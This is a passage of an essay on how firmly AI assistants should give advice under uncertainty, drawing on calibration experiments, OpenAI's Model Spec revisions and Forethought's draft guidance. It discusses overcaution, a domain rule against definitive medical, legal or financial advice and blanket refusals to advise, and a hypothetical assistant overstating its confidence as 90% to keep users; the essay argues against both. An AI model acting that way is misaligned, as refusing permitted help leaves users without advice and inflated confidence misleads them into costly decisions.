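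People's confidence in their own answers also moves towards the AI's, according to *As Confidence Aligns* (2025). This can make overconfident people better calibrated if the AI is less sure than they are, but an AI that overstates its confidence is less likely to have this effect.

Advice can raise people's confidence even when it is incomplete. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip. Those who received AI advice became more confident in both the AI and themselves. But the researchers had removed an important step from each plan, and people who relied on the advice tended not to notice. Even when an assistant is sure of everything in its answer, it should consider what it may have left out.

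These experiments support stating confidence honestly, but they also show that an honest assistant may fail to persuade people when it should. The assistant could try comparing its likely accuracy with the user's: "I'm about 70% sure this painting is Baroque. Most people do worse than that on these questions, so unless you know a lot about art, I'd go with my answer." This wording gives firm advice without inflating the probability, and researchers could test it against exaggerated confidence.

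### Firm advice needs a clear best option

The last premise, that firmness should follow stated confidence, has the weakest support. The cases break it in both directions:

| Decision | How sure the adviser is of the outcome | Why one option is or isn't clearly better | Firm advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two index funds that differ only in fees | Very unsure what either will be worth | The cheaper one leaves the saver with more whatever the market does | Yes |
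| Giving plasma to a patient on warfarin who is bleeding inside the skull | Unsure whether it will work | The patient may die without it | Yes |
| Cycling or taking the bus with a 20% chance of rain | Quite sure of the probability | For the first cyclist, both options are equally good | No |
| Imposing sanctions | Has fair estimates of success with and without them | The estimated benefit of 5 points could easily be an error | No |

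Advice should be as confident as the adviser is that one option is the best bet for this user, which is different from being sure that it will turn out best. For example, an adviser can be sure that having a mole examined is the best bet even though the mole is probably harmless and the examination will probably find nothing wrong.

How strongly an adviser should recommend an option also depends on how much better it is than the alternative. A shopper may be certain to save ten cents by choosing the cheaper of two identical umbrellas, but that is no reason for an adviser to insist on it. In the sanctions example, there was a 64% chance that sanctions helped at all. That might justify a slight preference for sanctions if they did no harm, but they also damage the economy, which could easily outweigh a small gain.

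Better prediction still tends to allow firm advice more often, as it does for the couple when the wedding gets closer. But this happens one decision at a time, and an assistant can adjust how firm its advice is without a rule about domains.

### What developers ask of their models

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don’t explicitly address". One of the Spec's five values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". That standard applies to every subject and names no domains.

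Another value is human agency, which limits how far firm advice can go. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about users who might regret a choice, such as sending an angry email. The model can point out what they have overlooked and "help the user reflect", but it must not act as if they had already changed their mind. An assistant can therefore argue strongly for seeing a doctor, but it must leave the decision to the user.

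An earlier version of the Spec, from October 2025, did single out domains. It told models that on sensitive topics, such as "legal, medical, and financial matters", they should inform users "without providing definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional" (OpenAI, 2025). All three fields have licensed professionals, but they are not all hard to predict. Doctors can answer some questions with near certainty, while nobody can reliably predict a share price, yet the rule treats medicine and finance the same way. Its examples also leave out foreign policy, which is harder to predict than much of medicine.

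OpenAI's sample answers drew finer distinctions than the rule. When a user asks whether to buy shares in a made-up company, the model should decline to give direct financial advice but add that index funds suit most people better than individual shares. Only refusing to advise counts as a violation. When a user gets dizzy on standing up, the model should explain that a sudden drop in blood pressure is the typical cause, mention other causes, and say when to see a doctor. Stating the diagnosis as fact is also a violation.

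Anthropic sets out how its model Claude should act, and why, in a document it calls a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts the document's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. An approach based on character would presumably leave how sure to sound in each case more to the model's judgement.

*Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, contains draft text on advice that a developer could add to a document of this kind. Under the draft, the AI should often ask questions first, but if the user wants a recommendation "and you have enough context, give it". The AI should also "be more willing to disagree when the stakes are high". The draft names no domains and has no rule about stated confidence. Its author spent only a couple of days on it and calls the conclusions very tentative.

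An assistant that can't say what the right answer is can still help the user look for it, as one of Forethought's examples shows. The head of an AI company asks whether to pause development after worrying signs in a new model. In the ideal reply, the assistant says "I can’t tell you what the right answer is", suggests options between pausing and carrying on, such as a 90-day pause with set criteria, and asks what evidence would make the company stop. Forethought found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mostly gave detailed analysis instead, and rarely questioned how the decision was being made. The approach in the ideal reply would also suit an official who asks about sanctions.

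Stakes are a better guide than domains to how firm advice should be, because they affect how much harm a wrong choice could do. But they don't determine how sure an assistant should be. Whether a mole is cancerous and whether a war will break out both matter a great deal, but a doctor can test the mole, while no test can settle whether there will be a war. The wording quoted here calls for honesty about uncertainty but includes no instruction for a model to check how often it has been right on similar questions.

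Better wording alone would not be enough. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". If training rewards firm answers, a written request for honesty may have limited effect.

### Whether caution sends users to worse advisers

A saver who hears "I can't tell you whether this share will go up" may turn to a commentator who claims to know. If so, an assistant that declines to predict could leave its users worse off.

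The experiments give this objection some support. When Li and colleagues' AI understated its confidence, people adopted less of its advice and gained only about half as much from it. Fregosi and colleagues measured how people with a wrong answer responded to correct advice, using a score that is above 1 when people reject the advice more often than they accept it. The score was 0.53 when the AI expressed high confidence and 5.96 when it expressed low confidence. However, in both experiments people's only alternative to the AI's advice was their own judgement, so the results can't show how many would have gone to another adviser.

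Suppose an assistant's forecasts are right 60% of the time and a confident pundit's are right 52% of the time. If honesty drives 30% of users to the pundit, the average accuracy of the advice people follow is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 52% = 57.6%.

If the assistant claimed to be 90% sure, it might keep all its users and raise the average to 60%. But they would all then believe the forecasts were much more reliable than they are. Some would skip insurance or put their savings into one company, and their losses could easily outweigh a gain of 2.4 points. For share prices, the assistant and the pundit may both be right about half the time, so the assistant would gain almost nothing by keeping the user.

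The objection is strongest where the assistant is unsure but still clearly better than the alternatives, and in that case it can honestly say both. Understating its confidence is also a calibration error, so an assistant that hedges everything in an "unpredictable" domain also violates the fourth premise. Gaertig and Simmons found that people were slightly more likely to follow advice that came with a range, which suggests that an assistant can admit uncertainty without losing influence.

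The AI can also add to its firm advice to diversify a warning to be wary of anyone who claims to be able to predict this share price, which gives the saver a reason not to go to the commentator.

### Who decides which domains are predictable

A developer who ranks domains has to make choices that other people can reasonably dispute. Political prices on Kalshi had the best Brier score of five domains and the worst calibration, so their rank depends on the measure. The rank of politics also depends on which questions are included. Kahneman and Klein put the predictability of long-term politics close to zero, but the Good Judgment Project did well on political questions that resolved within a year.

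The people who rank domains by predictability may also have their own interests. A company worried about lawsuits might call medicine unpredictable because medical mistakes are expensive. Economists might object to a low rank for economics, and their objection would be fair if the ranking relied on recession forecasts but the user had asked about the effect of a tax. Rankings can also become outdated, and AI forecasters may be making the ranking of short-range politics outdated now.

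These disputes don't always matter. In the ceasefire example, where the model's 90% had a weight of 0.4, putting its record anywhere between 50% and 70% gives an estimate between 66% and 78%. The traveller's refundable booking was worthwhile if the chance of failure was above 10%, so the advice is the same throughout that range. Disagreement about the domain also matters less when a model is better at judging single questions, because its stated confidence then gets more weight. With a weight of 0.8, the estimate would range only from 82% to 86%.

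A developer could avoid ranking domains by publishing the assistant's results for narrow types of question. For each type, it could show how often claims made with 70% or 90% confidence were right, how many cases there were, and who chose them. Outsiders could then check the figures or add questions. For many questions about the effects of sanctions and other policies, the developer would have no results to publish. It would still have to decide how confident the assistant should sound on those questions, but users could see that it was relying on judgement rather than measured results.
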